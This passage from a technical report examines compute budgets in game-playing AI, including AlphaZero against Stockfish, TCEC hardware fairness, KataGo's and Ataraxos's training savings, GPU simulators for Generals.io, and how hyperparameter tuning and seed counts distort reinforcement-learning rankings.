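Braun's training used as many simulations as playing a million moves at 100,000 simulations each. If the trade-off between training and search measured in Hex also held in chess, it would take about 9.6 million such moves, or roughly 185,000 games, for ten times as much training to save as many simulations in play as it added. Nobody has shown that it does hold in chess, and Braun would probably need a larger network to benefit from the extra training.

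### Predicting large boards from small ones

Jones also found that experiments on small boards predicted the results of experiments on larger boards, which need more compute. On every board, the best achievable rating stays flat at first, then rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and levels off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed to beat random play by about 4 and the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. Jones fitted one curve with five parameters to the smaller boards and used it to predict the larger ones. The prediction error shrank exponentially with each board size added to the fit.

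Reaching perfect play on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If the factor of 7 still held, an 11×11 board would need 49 times as much compute, or about six days on the same card. Jones stopped at 9×9 because it was the largest board on which the reference program, MoHex, could play perfectly.

Jones warns that such smooth curves might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros later found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Those results support the steady rise with training compute, but they are not evidence that small boards can predict results on large ones, or for the exchange rate between training and search.

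### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The best-known dispute about play-time compute began in December 2017, when *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish without losing a game. A year later, DeepMind published the results of a longer match under different conditions.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
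|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo | 100 | 52 |
| Clock | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 CPU cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's processors | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 CPU cores |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero and Stockfish | 80,000 and 70 million | 60,000 and 60 million |

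TPUs are Google's AI chips. A thread is one of the parallel streams of work that an engine splits its search into. A hash table stores results for positions the engine has already examined so that it doesn't have to analyze them again.

In a statement printed in full in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the 2017 match a comparison of "apples to orangutans". Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it spot critical moments and spend longer on them, he wrote, and a fixed minute per move made that useless. He added that the version was a year old, ran on far more threads than anyone had properly tested, and had a hash table that was much too small. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions, though he also thought DeepMind could have made AlphaZero stronger with more work.

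The forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* gives the arithmetic behind the hash table complaint. At 70 million positions a second and 10 bytes per position, Stockfish would write 700 MB a second and fill its 1 GB table in about 1.4 seconds, while each move lasted 60 seconds. One participant asked whether anyone had measured a benefit from a larger table.

The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero was using Google's supercomputer in its match against Stockfish, while Stockfish was running on something like his laptop. He confused the hardware used for training with the hardware used for play. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games but only four in the match. Training for chess took about nine hours, so generating the games took about 45,000 TPU-hours. The match machine would have needed about 15 months to do the same amount of computation.

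*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) compares a first-generation TPU to a Titan V, a graphics card anyone could buy. ChessBase adds that a $1,200 gaming card performed almost as well. The paper also explains that Stockfish and AlphaZero could not simply share a machine, because Stockfish can't use graphics processors or TPUs and AlphaZero is designed for them.

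AlphaZero's lead roughly halved in the 2018 match, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. (ChessBase reported a lead of 104 Elo in that match, but a score of 57.45% corresponds to 52 Elo.) We can't tell how much each of Romstad's objections contributed, because DeepMind changed the clock, threads and hash table together and also used an updated AlphaZero. Stockfish's age seems to have mattered little, since a version from January 2018 did about as badly, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018). With a strong book of prepared opening moves, Stockfish won more games but not the match.

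DeepMind also ran matches in which AlphaZero had less time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Pete reports that Stockfish won only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero. AlphaZero could therefore have won on a machine ten times slower, which answers most of the complaint about hardware better than comparing chips would.

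### How the clock can favor one engine

Both engines play better with more thinking time. AlphaZero gained more from it than Stockfish did in the 2017 paper, but Braun's matches show the opposite. There, the network needed 1,000 times as many simulations to raise its rating from 2,456 to 3,251, while Stockfish needed only about 20 times as many positions to keep up.

The two results come from very different amounts of search. Braun's Stockfish examined at most 200,000 positions per move, as many as DeepMind's could examine in three milliseconds. Stockfish also ran on one thread in Braun's tests and 64 in DeepMind's, and extra threads repeat some of one another's work. *Useful data*, a copy of the Stockfish project's wiki, reports that in fast games with 64 threads the engine needs to examine about twice as many positions as with one thread to play at the same strength.

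An engine's ranking can therefore depend on the clock, just as a learning method's ranking can depend on the training budget.

### Tournaments with two kinds of machine

Engine tournaments face the same mismatch every season. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) gives both sides the same clock but uses two machines, one for engines that run on ordinary processors (CPUs) and one for engines that need graphics processors (GPUs). Stockfish runs on the CPU machine, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's principles, runs on the GPU machine.

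Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) lists two server CPUs with 512 threads in total and eight RTX 5090 graphics cards for the season that began in May 2025. Engines get more time in the higher divisions. Under the rules of an earlier season, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) allowed 30 minutes per side plus 10 seconds a move in the lower divisions, and 120 minutes plus 15 seconds a move in the final.

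Organizers have tried other solutions. In Season 17, TCEC ran separate leagues for CPU and GPU engines before a joint playoff, according to Chessdom. Chess.com's championship also uses two machines, but it has kept them the same for years, according to the engine developer Andrew Grant. Changes in an engine's ranking there must therefore come from changes to its software or its rivals' software. TCEC's 2025 upgrade raised CPU threads from 104 to 512 and replaced two GPUs with eight, so a comparison across that upgrade reflects both better software and faster machines.

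Grant made this point in a discussion that began when Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, asked whether 512 CPU threads against eight GPUs was fair to Leela, which had lost six finals in a row to Stockfish. Jonathan Rosenthal replied that the two CPUs have a combined power rating of 720 watts and the GPUs 4,600. He put the price of a refurbished CPU at about $5,000 and of a GPU at about $2,500, and noted that the GPU machine also has CPUs. Chessdom gives 3,600 watts for the GPUs, which is still five times the figure for the CPUs.

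Stockfish won on what looks like the smaller budget, so hardware is a poor explanation for its victories. If Leela had won on these machines, it would be hard to tell whether the program or the hardware was responsible. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Leela did not reach the Season 29 final in 2026.

### Equal time, money, energy or positions

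TCEC could equalize something other than time by keeping both machines and changing the clocks. The next table starts from 120 minutes per side and uses Rosenthal's prices and power ratings. These sources don't give current search speeds for both engines, so the last row uses the thousand-to-one ratio from the 2018 AlphaZero match.

| Equal resource | Stockfish's time | Leela's time | Question it answers |
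|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | Which engine wins on these two machines? |
| Money | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | Which engine plays better for the same hardware cost? |
| Energy | 120 minutes | 19 minutes | Which engine plays better for the same electricity? |
| Positions searched | 7 seconds | 120 minutes | Which engine gets more out of each position? |

Equal time is the natural rule for a tournament and for anyone who already owns both kinds of hardware, but the result depends on which machines are used.

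Matching systems by hardware price suits a buyer, but the result depends on which prices the organizer uses. Comparing refurbished CPUs with new GPUs is odd, though Rosenthal couldn't find the CPUs new. Including the price of the rest of each machine would also change the ratio.

Giving each engine equal energy avoids relying on market prices and is useful for anyone running an engine around the clock. But a power rating gives only the maximum draw, so a fair match would need a meter on each machine. With Chessdom's figure of 3,600 watts, Leela would get 24 minutes instead of 19. Caps on power and price are workable in practice. A 2026 student-style computing contest for single-board computers, run by SBCC, limits each entry to 250 watts and $6,000.

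Stockfish would have little chance against Leela if both evaluated the same number of positions. In *Leela vs Stockfish* (Mike, 2019), Leela evaluated one position per move and scored 91.5% against Stockfish 10, which evaluated 750. This shows how much a large network can extract from a single evaluation, but the comparison doesn't account for how much longer that evaluation takes. The number of Stockfish positions equivalent to one simulation also changes with the search budget. In Braun's matches, it was about 100 at the 100-simulation level but only about two at the 100,000 level.

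Even when two networks share a design, the measured gap in strength can depend on whether they get equal simulations, time or arithmetic. Braun trained a small network to imitate one 13 times its size. With 64 simulations each, the small network was 291 Elo weaker. With equal time, it could run 186 simulations to the large network's 64 and was still 166 Elo weaker. It matched the large network only with equal arithmetic, which allowed it 850 simulations.

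The small network couldn't use that allowance in a real game because, besides running the network, the program has to update the board, list the legal moves and keep track of the search. These tasks take as long for a small network as for a large one, so the 166-point deficit is the relevant result for timed games.

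## Reaching the same strength for less: Go, Stratego and Generals.io

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. After AlphaZero, several teams trained similar programs with vastly different amounts of compute. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) introduced KataGo, which used the least, and compared it with three others.

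| Program | Developer | Training hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | DeepMind | 5,000 TPUs for about 3 days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | 2,000 V100 GPUs for 13 to 14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | Online volunteers | Volunteers' machines over several years | At least 10 times KataGo's compute |
| KataGo | David Wu, Jane Street | About 27 V100 GPUs for 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

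A TPU-year is one TPU running for a year, and a GPU-year is one GPU running for a year. The two chips do different amounts of work in that time, so the table doesn't show that ELF OpenGo needed more compute than AlphaZero. If one TPU did as much work as one V100, a 2017 data-center GPU, AlphaZero would have used 29 times as much compute as KataGo. That figure is only a guess, and Wu reports no games between the two programs. The comparison between KataGo and ELF is much firmer, because both trained on V100s and they played each other. KataGo used 1/53 as much GPU time as ELF.

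### How KataGo saves compute

KataGo starts from random play and learns the way AlphaZero does. In this kind of training, the value and the policy need different data. The value needs many games because each game has only one result, while the policy needs long searches because the result of a short search rarely differs from what the policy already predicted. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations on every move, which suits the policy but produces few games.

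KataGo varies its search effort between moves. On a random quarter of turns, it runs 600 simulations and stores the position for training, and on the rest it runs only 100 and stores nothing. The average is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 simulations a turn. For the same compute as running 600 on every turn, this gives 2.7 times as many finished games but two-thirds as many examples for training the policy. After two days of training, the limits rise to 1,000 and 200.

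KataGo also prunes the policy's training targets. AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search sometimes tries moves the network would ignore. Even a good move can look bad after one simulation, and the search then drops it. KataGo therefore gives every move it tries a minimum number of simulations:

minimum = √(2 × P × N)

P is the move's probability after the noise, and N is the number of simulations so far. A move with a probability of 2% gets at least 5 simulations out of 600. Most of these moves are bad, and a network that copied the visit counts would learn to play them occasionally. So after the search, KataGo subtracts the visits that the normal selection rule would not have made and removes any move left with a single visit, while a move that turned out to be good keeps its visits.

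The third technique, global pooling, helps the network take the whole board into account. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer computes a point's values from nearby points. But in Go, distant areas can matter a great deal. In a fight called a ko, for example, a player may not recapture a stone immediately and must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, so the number of threats available across the board can decide the fight. At a few layers, KataGo computes the average and maximum of certain features over the whole board, turns them into adjustments and adds these at every point.

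Finally, KataGo learns to predict the margin of victory and who will own each of the 361 points at the end, as well as the winner. If Black loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, so the network needs many games to find it. The ownership target shows the error in that corner directly.

Three smaller changes help too. KataGo predicts the opponent's next move as an extra training task. It receives facts about Go as input, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones and whether a common capturing sequence would work. It also starts with a small network. By Wu's rough formula, one evaluation of the first network takes about a twenty-fourth as much computation as one of the final network, which KataGo began using only after 7.5 of the 19 days.

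### What each technique contributes

Wu measured the techniques' effects with ablations, which are training runs with one component removed, each lasting about two days. The table shows how much weaker KataGo was without each component after the same amount of compute, and how much longer the weaker version would have to train to catch up.

| Removed component | Type | Elo lost | Extra training needed |
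|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the search effort | General | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Minimum simulations and pruning | General | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | General | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | Go-specific | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go facts as input, and shortcuts for ending games | Go-specific | 161 | 1.55 times |

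The factors for the four general techniques multiply to 3.6 and those for the two Go-specific techniques to 2.6, for a combined factor of 9.1. Multiplying them assumes that each technique helps as much with the others as without them, but Wu only tested removing one technique at a time.

General techniques are also hard to separate from Go-specific ones. Ownership of points exists only in Go and similar games, but Wu draws a general rule from predicting it, which is that when a result is made up of smaller results, a network will probably learn faster if it predicts those as well. Developers of a program for another game would have to find that game's equivalent of ownership.

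The ablations explain a factor of about 9 in the 50-fold saving, leaving a factor of about 5.5. Wu suspects that the factors in the table are too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. Differences in engineering probably account for some of the rest, and the growing network, which Wu didn't ablate, may too. ELF's settings also used a lot of compute, with 1,600 simulations on every move, twice as many as AlphaZero and at least four times KataGo's average.

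### Testing KataGo against ELF

Training a program with less compute means little unless it is at least as strong. Wu ran three 400-game matches between KataGo and ELF's final network, each on a single V100.

| Conditions | KataGo's wins | KataGo's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 simulations per move for both | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds per move | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds per move, with ELF running more simulations at once | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

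KataGo beat ELF with equal simulations and with equal time, so its lead doesn't depend on which of the two we equalize. In the equal-time match, ELF ran 16,000 simulations in its nine seconds per move.

Wu also estimated the saving by counting the network evaluations in self-play, weighting each by the size of the network, and comparing ratings at equal totals. This method also gives a factor of about 50. The figure is rough because Wu had to estimate ELF's total from the average length of its games, but unlike a comparison of GPU time, it isn't affected by differences in hardware or in how busy each team kept its GPUs.

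The comparison with Leela Zero, in which KataGo came out about ten times as efficient, is less certain. Leela Zero's final network had twice as many layers as KataGo's and used the same number of simulations in the test games, which favored Leela Zero. It also learned from some games that ELF's networks had generated, and Wu didn't count the compute that produced them. On the other hand, bugs slowed the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's training.

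### Stratego: DeepNash

In Go, both players can see the whole board. Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, so players can bluff, and a good player has to be unpredictable.

Hidden information makes both self-play and search harder. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that plays mostly rock will teach its copy to play paper, which teaches the next copy to play scissors, and this cycle can repeat forever. Search is harder because a player doesn't know which position to search from. In Texas hold'em poker, an opponent can have 1,326 hands, while Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces. DeepMind (2022) gave this scale as the reason its Stratego program, DeepNash, doesn't search.

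*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepNash avoids cycling between strategies. Training starts from a reference strategy and reduces the learner's reward for deviating from it, which makes the learner settle on one strategy. That strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In simple games, these strategies provably approach one that no opponent can exploit.

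DeepNash trained for 7.21 million updates on 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and placed third in both the yearly and all-time rankings.

DeepNash's opponents on Gravon were not the best in the world. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that many strong players had already left the site, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

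### Stratego: Ataraxos

Ataraxos, which Sokota and colleagues built and described in *Nature* in 2026, also penalizes the learner for becoming too predictable, but it changes the penalty gradually. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink during training. If the penalty falls too quickly, the program improves fast at first but becomes predictable and stops learning. If it falls too slowly, the program stays weak.

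Ataraxos also trains only on moves that it estimates were much better or worse than expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and, surprisingly, reduced the number of steps Ataraxos needed to reach a given strength.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches when it plays. A second network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples many of these predictions, plays out its candidate moves from each one and uses the results to adjust its policy for that position. With 1,000 playouts of 40 moves, the search took about 1.26 seconds a move on one H100 GPU and raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218.

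In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for every win. All 20 games are public in AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked for a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. The best available comparison is through Niemeijer, who beat DeepNash at the 2023 demonstration and lost heavily to Ataraxos.

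### Three ratios and what they show together

Training Ataraxos took 16 H100s for a week, or 2,688 H100-hours. Training the network that guesses hidden pieces took 4 H100s for four days, or another 384. Together, the 3,072 H100-hours cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices and would cost about $8,400 at the October 2026 rate of $2.74 an hour.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
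| Cost of training | $3.0 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 | About 1/500 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | About 1/30 |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion | About 1/100 |

Any one of these ratios alone could be misleading. A program can need fewer games because it does more computation on each one, as the Atari agents with high replay ratios do. Or it can cost less because a fast simulator supplies more games for less money. Ataraxos used fewer games and each one cost less, so neither explanation fits, and most of its saving must come from learning more from each game.

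The ratios also split the saving into three parts. Ataraxos played 30 times fewer games, trained on about 3.3 times fewer examples from each game, and cost about 5 times less per example. Together these reduce the cost by a factor of about 500 (30 × 3.3 × 5).

The three factors are rough. DeepNash makes two decisions per move, first choosing a piece and then a destination, while Ataraxos chooses both at once. If DeepNash's count includes both decisions, up to half of the gap in examples could come from how the teams count.

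The cost estimate for DeepNash is the least reliable. Perolat and colleagues used 1,024 TPU nodes, but one DeepNash author supplied the type of TPU and the length of the run (two to three months) from memory. Sokota and colleagues estimated the cost by applying 2025 rental prices to these figures.

The 1/500 ratio covers only the main training run. Including the second network would add 14% to the compute. The ratio also leaves out Sokota and colleagues' ablations and the experiments they ran to develop the method and choose its settings. It excludes play-time compute too, but that is small. Ataraxos would need about 4.5 H100-hours to play 20 games of average self-play length.

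Since DeepNash doesn't search, the fairest comparison of training would use Ataraxos without its search. Sokota and colleagues didn't test that version against top players in full Stratego. In Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, their program without search won a 50-game series against each of the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. Search improved its record against the top-ranked player, again Niemeijer, from 26–21 to 31–14, not counting draws.

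### Generals.io and simulators that run on GPUs

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players spread armies across a grid and try to capture the enemy general. Each player sees only the area around their own territory. Straka and colleagues trained an agent for seven days on four H200 GPUs (the H200 is a successor to the H100), using 672 GPU-hours. The agent ranked first in the public ladder's weekly standings ten times in a row. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18 while running on a laptop without a GPU.

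*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes an earlier agent by the same lead researcher. Its simulator ran on CPUs and couldn't produce games fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Training from scratch was too slow, so the agent first learned to imitate moves from 16,320 human games. It also needed extra rewards for gaining land and armies, because without them it always settled into an extremely aggressive style that good defenders could beat. The agent reached the top 25 on the ladder.

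The new simulator runs many games at once and keeps them in the GPU's memory, so the program never has to move boards between processors.

| Simulator | Hardware | Game turns per second |
|---|---|---|
| Old | CPU with 64 threads | 8,800 |
| New | Same CPU | 684,000 |
| New | One H200 GPU | 42.8 million |

Better software made the simulator 78 times faster, and moving it to a GPU made it another 63 times faster. By the listed settings, the final run used about 41 billion turns. The old simulator would have needed 54 days to produce them. The new one could do it in 16 minutes at its top speed, which it reaches only with 262,144 games running at once. The training run used 512 games per GPU. At that setting, simulating the same turns would take one to five GPU-hours, still less than 1% of the total.

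Ataraxos has a similar simulator, designed to process about 10 million Stratego positions a second. At that speed, its 208 billion steps take about six hours on one GPU.

A simulator is only useful if it reproduces the real game, so Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked human games in theirs and compared every square of the board with the official game after every turn. They found no differences.

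Steps that take little compute also change which training methods are worth using. Like Ataraxos, the Generals.io agent trains only on the moves with the largest estimated effect, in its case a quarter of all moves. In a one-GPU test, this doubled the number of training rounds the program completed in a day. All the versions that discarded some moves finished 150 to 250 Elo ahead of the version that used every move, but after equal numbers of game turns the versions were about equally strong. So in Generals.io the technique saves computation but little or no experience, whereas in Stratego it saved both.

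Extra rewards for land and armies also help less as the compute budget grows. After one day of training on one GPU, an agent with these rewards was 150 Elo ahead of one without them, but after two days it was only 90 ahead. The final agent had enough compute to train without them.

### Dividing up the savings

The savings have four possible sources, and only some of them have numbers.

| Source of the saving | KataGo against ELF | Ataraxos against DeepNash |
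|---|---|---|
| Total saving | About 50 times | About 500 times |
| Better algorithms | At least 9 times, if the ablations multiply | Probably most of the saving, including 30 times fewer games |
| Faster simulators | None, in the estimate that counts only network evaluations | Part of the factor of 5 per example |
| Newer hardware | None, since both used V100s | Part of the factor of 5 per example |
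| Coming second | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

Newer hardware and a faster simulator can't explain most of the saving in Stratego. Together with every other change that affected the cost of an example, they reduced that cost by a net factor of about 5. Either could have contributed more than that if Ataraxos also made each example more expensive in some other way, such as by using a larger network.

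A later team has an advantage because it knows the goal is reachable and can copy what worked. KataGo's developers took two ideas from earlier programs, growing the network during training (from Leela Zero) and predicting the opponent's reply (from a Facebook program). The Generals.io agent uses a method of selecting moves taken from Ataraxos. These ideas are also better algorithms, so the advantage of coming later overlaps with the advantage of better algorithms. The later team's reported compute also leaves out the compute used to discover these ideas.

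Rerun shows how much compute can be saved by starting with the final settings of an earlier system, OpenAI Five. But following an earlier system doesn't guarantee a saving, as ELF replicated AlphaZero and still took 74 GPU-years.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to measure such savings. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

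If the compute needed halved every 16 months, a 50-fold saving would take about seven and a half years, but KataGo's paper first appeared in 2019, the same year as ELF's. In Stratego, the number of games fell 30-fold in three years, halving about every seven months.

These rates aren't directly comparable. Hernandez and Brown counted arithmetic operations, while the figures for KataGo and ELF are in GPU time or network evaluations, and those for Stratego are in games. The AlexNet figure covers work by many research groups over seven years, while each game figure compares only two programs. Part of the difference probably arises because the older program in each pair had developers who wanted strong play and had thousands of chips to get it.

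## The budgets that results leave out: tuning, repeated runs and test games

The savings in Go and Stratego are calculated by comparing one final training run with another. Teams also use a great deal of compute before and after that run to try out settings, test designs that turn out not to work, train again to find out how much of a score was luck, and play test games to measure strength.

The $43.20 that Braun spent on training a chess network covers only the run that produced the final player. Braun also built and dropped several designs. In one, the network predicted how much search each position needed, and repeated attempts finished 60 to 100 Elo behind comparable training with a fixed amount of search. Another shared results between move orders that lead to the same position, but it saved less than 0.2% of network evaluations and made the search about 8% slower. Someone repeating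 Braun's run can skip these experiments, just as OpenAI skipped most of its own when it trained Rerun, but adapting the method to another game would probably require similar ones.

### How tuning produces a lead

Suppose two labs test the same method under different names. Its scores across randomly chosen settings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.50 of the human level and a standard deviation of 0.10. Each lab tries a number of settings and reports its best score.

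| Settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.75 |

The lab that tries 100 settings can expect to report a score 22% higher than the lab that tries 5. It also has a 100/105, or 95%, chance of reporting the higher score, because all 105 scores come from the same distribution.

The 0.75 could come from good settings, luck or both. If the spread in scores comes entirely from the settings, the winning settings are good, and the other lab could have found them too. If it comes entirely from luck, retraining with the winning settings gives 0.50 on average. If each accounts for half of the variance, the retrained agent should score about 0.63. A lab can remove the effect of luck by choosing its settings on one set of runs and reporting scores from new runs, but a larger search still gives an advantage.

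### Expected score for a given tuning budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting a curve instead of a single best score. The curve shows the best score a team could expect after trying 1, 2, 3 or more random settings. It takes no extra training, because a team that has tried N settings already has the data. With the N scores sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate for a budget of n tries is

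expected best = sum over i of score_i × [(i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n]

The term (i/N)^n is the probability that n random draws from the results are all score i or lower. Subtracting the same probability for the next lower score gives the probability that score i is the best of the n draws.

For example, five settings might score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. One random try has an expected score of 0.50. With two tries, the probability that the best score is 0.6 is (4/5)² − (3/5)² = 0.28. Multiplying each of the five scores by its probability of being the best and adding the results gives an expected best score of 0.58.

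Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is slightly too low, because the formula allows the same result to come up twice. A lab wouldn't normally spend two tries on identical runs. Averaging over all pairs of different results gives 0.60 in the example. The gap is larger for five tries, where the formula gives 0.66 and averaging over different results gives 0.70. Tang and colleagues also found that when the expected best score of 20 tries was estimated from 50 tries, standard 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

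Dodge and colleagues tested their method on language tasks. In one, they compared logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with a neural network at classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression did better for budgets below 10 settings, and the neural network for larger ones. They also used the method to estimate how much tuning it would take to match published scores. For one paper, they estimated about 18 GPU-days, which the paper hadn't reported.

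### Settings chosen on one budget and used on another

Game-playing agents have many settings to tune. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted 16 for DQN and 25 for Rainbow, excluding network design.

The best settings depend on how much the agent plays. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tuned DER and DrQ(ε) at both 100,000 steps and 40 million frames, and found that the best settings for one budget mostly did not carry over to the other. The two settings that most needed retuning were the replay ratio and a tiny constant in the learning rule. Few researchers would think to tune the constant, which exists mainly to prevent division by very small numbers.

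Good settings for one agent usually worked for the other, but they often failed on a different game. The ranking of batch sizes in Kangaroo, for example, could be the reverse of the ranking in Gopher. This is a problem because researchers commonly tune on three to five games and then run the full set. Checking how well settings transfer takes a lot of compute. The study's 108,000 runs each took at least two hours on a P100, which adds up to about 25 years on one chip.

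Adkins and colleagues measure how much an algorithm depends on tuning for each game. They take its average score when each game has its own best settings and subtract its average score when all games share the best single group of settings.

| Settings | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

Tuning separately for each game gives an average score of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, while the best shared settings, Z, give 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.15. Adkins and colleagues applied this measure to variants of PPO in 4.3 million training runs on simulated robots. The variants that raised the tuned score also raised the sensitivity, so part of their apparent improvement came from relying more on tuning.

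Tuning separately for each task also makes the choice of settings less repeatable. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), repeated tuning on single tasks produced widely different learning rates for DQN, while repeated tuning of one rate for all tasks produced a narrow range.

In the largest study so far, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), Omi, Bae and colleagues used nearly a million GPU-hours to tune ten algorithms that learn from recordings. They tuned them on 114 sets of recordings, half from Atari games, and ran about 200 trials for most combinations of algorithm and recordings.

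On Atari, the ranking of algorithms was fairly stable after 10 to 25 tuning trials, though the best scores kept rising. On robot control and navigation, most of the gain in scores came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. A team could therefore find strong settings for every algorithm and still rank them incorrectly.

Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more between settings than between repeated runs with the same settings in 92% of the combinations. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Repeated runs therefore can't make up for a poor search, but they matter a lot once the search has found good settings. These results probably don't reflect the fact that, when an agent learns from live play, bad settings also lead it to collect bad data.

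### What 100 runs did to a published ranking

Two runs with identical settings can end with very different scores, because the network starts from random numbers and the agent explores at random. Researchers usually start each run from a different random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues measured how much the number of runs matters on Atari 100k, where published results mostly came from three or five runs. They ran five algorithms (DER, OTRainbow, DrQ(ε), CURL and SPR) 100 times on each of the 26 games, for 13,000 training runs. They then drew small groups of runs at random, thousands of times, to see what a team with only a few runs might have reported.

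The published order didn't hold up well:

- OTRainbow had a higher published median than DER, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be the better algorithm.
- CURL also had a higher published median than DER. Its developers had used a procedure that takes a maximum over several test scores, while DER's score came from the end of training. Scored in CURL's way, DER did far better than CURL's published result.
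- SPR's expected median was 0.03 higher with 5 runs than with 100. That is more than a third of its average lead over DrQ(ε), which was 0.08.

Comparing algorithms by their median score takes far more runs than most teams can do. A team could reliably detect a 10% improvement with 100 runs per algorithm, but only a 25% improvement with 25 runs. Even when Agarwal and colleagues compared SPR with itself, using 100 runs on each side, differences of 20% were possible.

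One BBF run on all 26 games takes about 130 A100-hours, so a hundred runs would take about 13,000, or a year and a half on one A100.

### The interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommended two tools that get more out of a few runs. The first is the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the runs from all games and averages the middle half. Take eight scores:

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.3, 1.5, 12

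The IQM is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 1.3)/4 = 0.60. The plain mean is 2.0, almost entirely because of one score of 12. The median is 0.45 and wouldn't change if the 1.3 became 5. The IQM averages the middle half of the scores, so it is less noisy than the median and less affected by extreme scores than the mean.

The IQM also hides failures, since an agent that scores zero in a fifth of its runs can have the same IQM as one that does tolerably well in those runs. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prefer the mean for this reason when the aim is an algorithm that works reliably on every problem. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of the human level, counting scores above that level as no shortfall.

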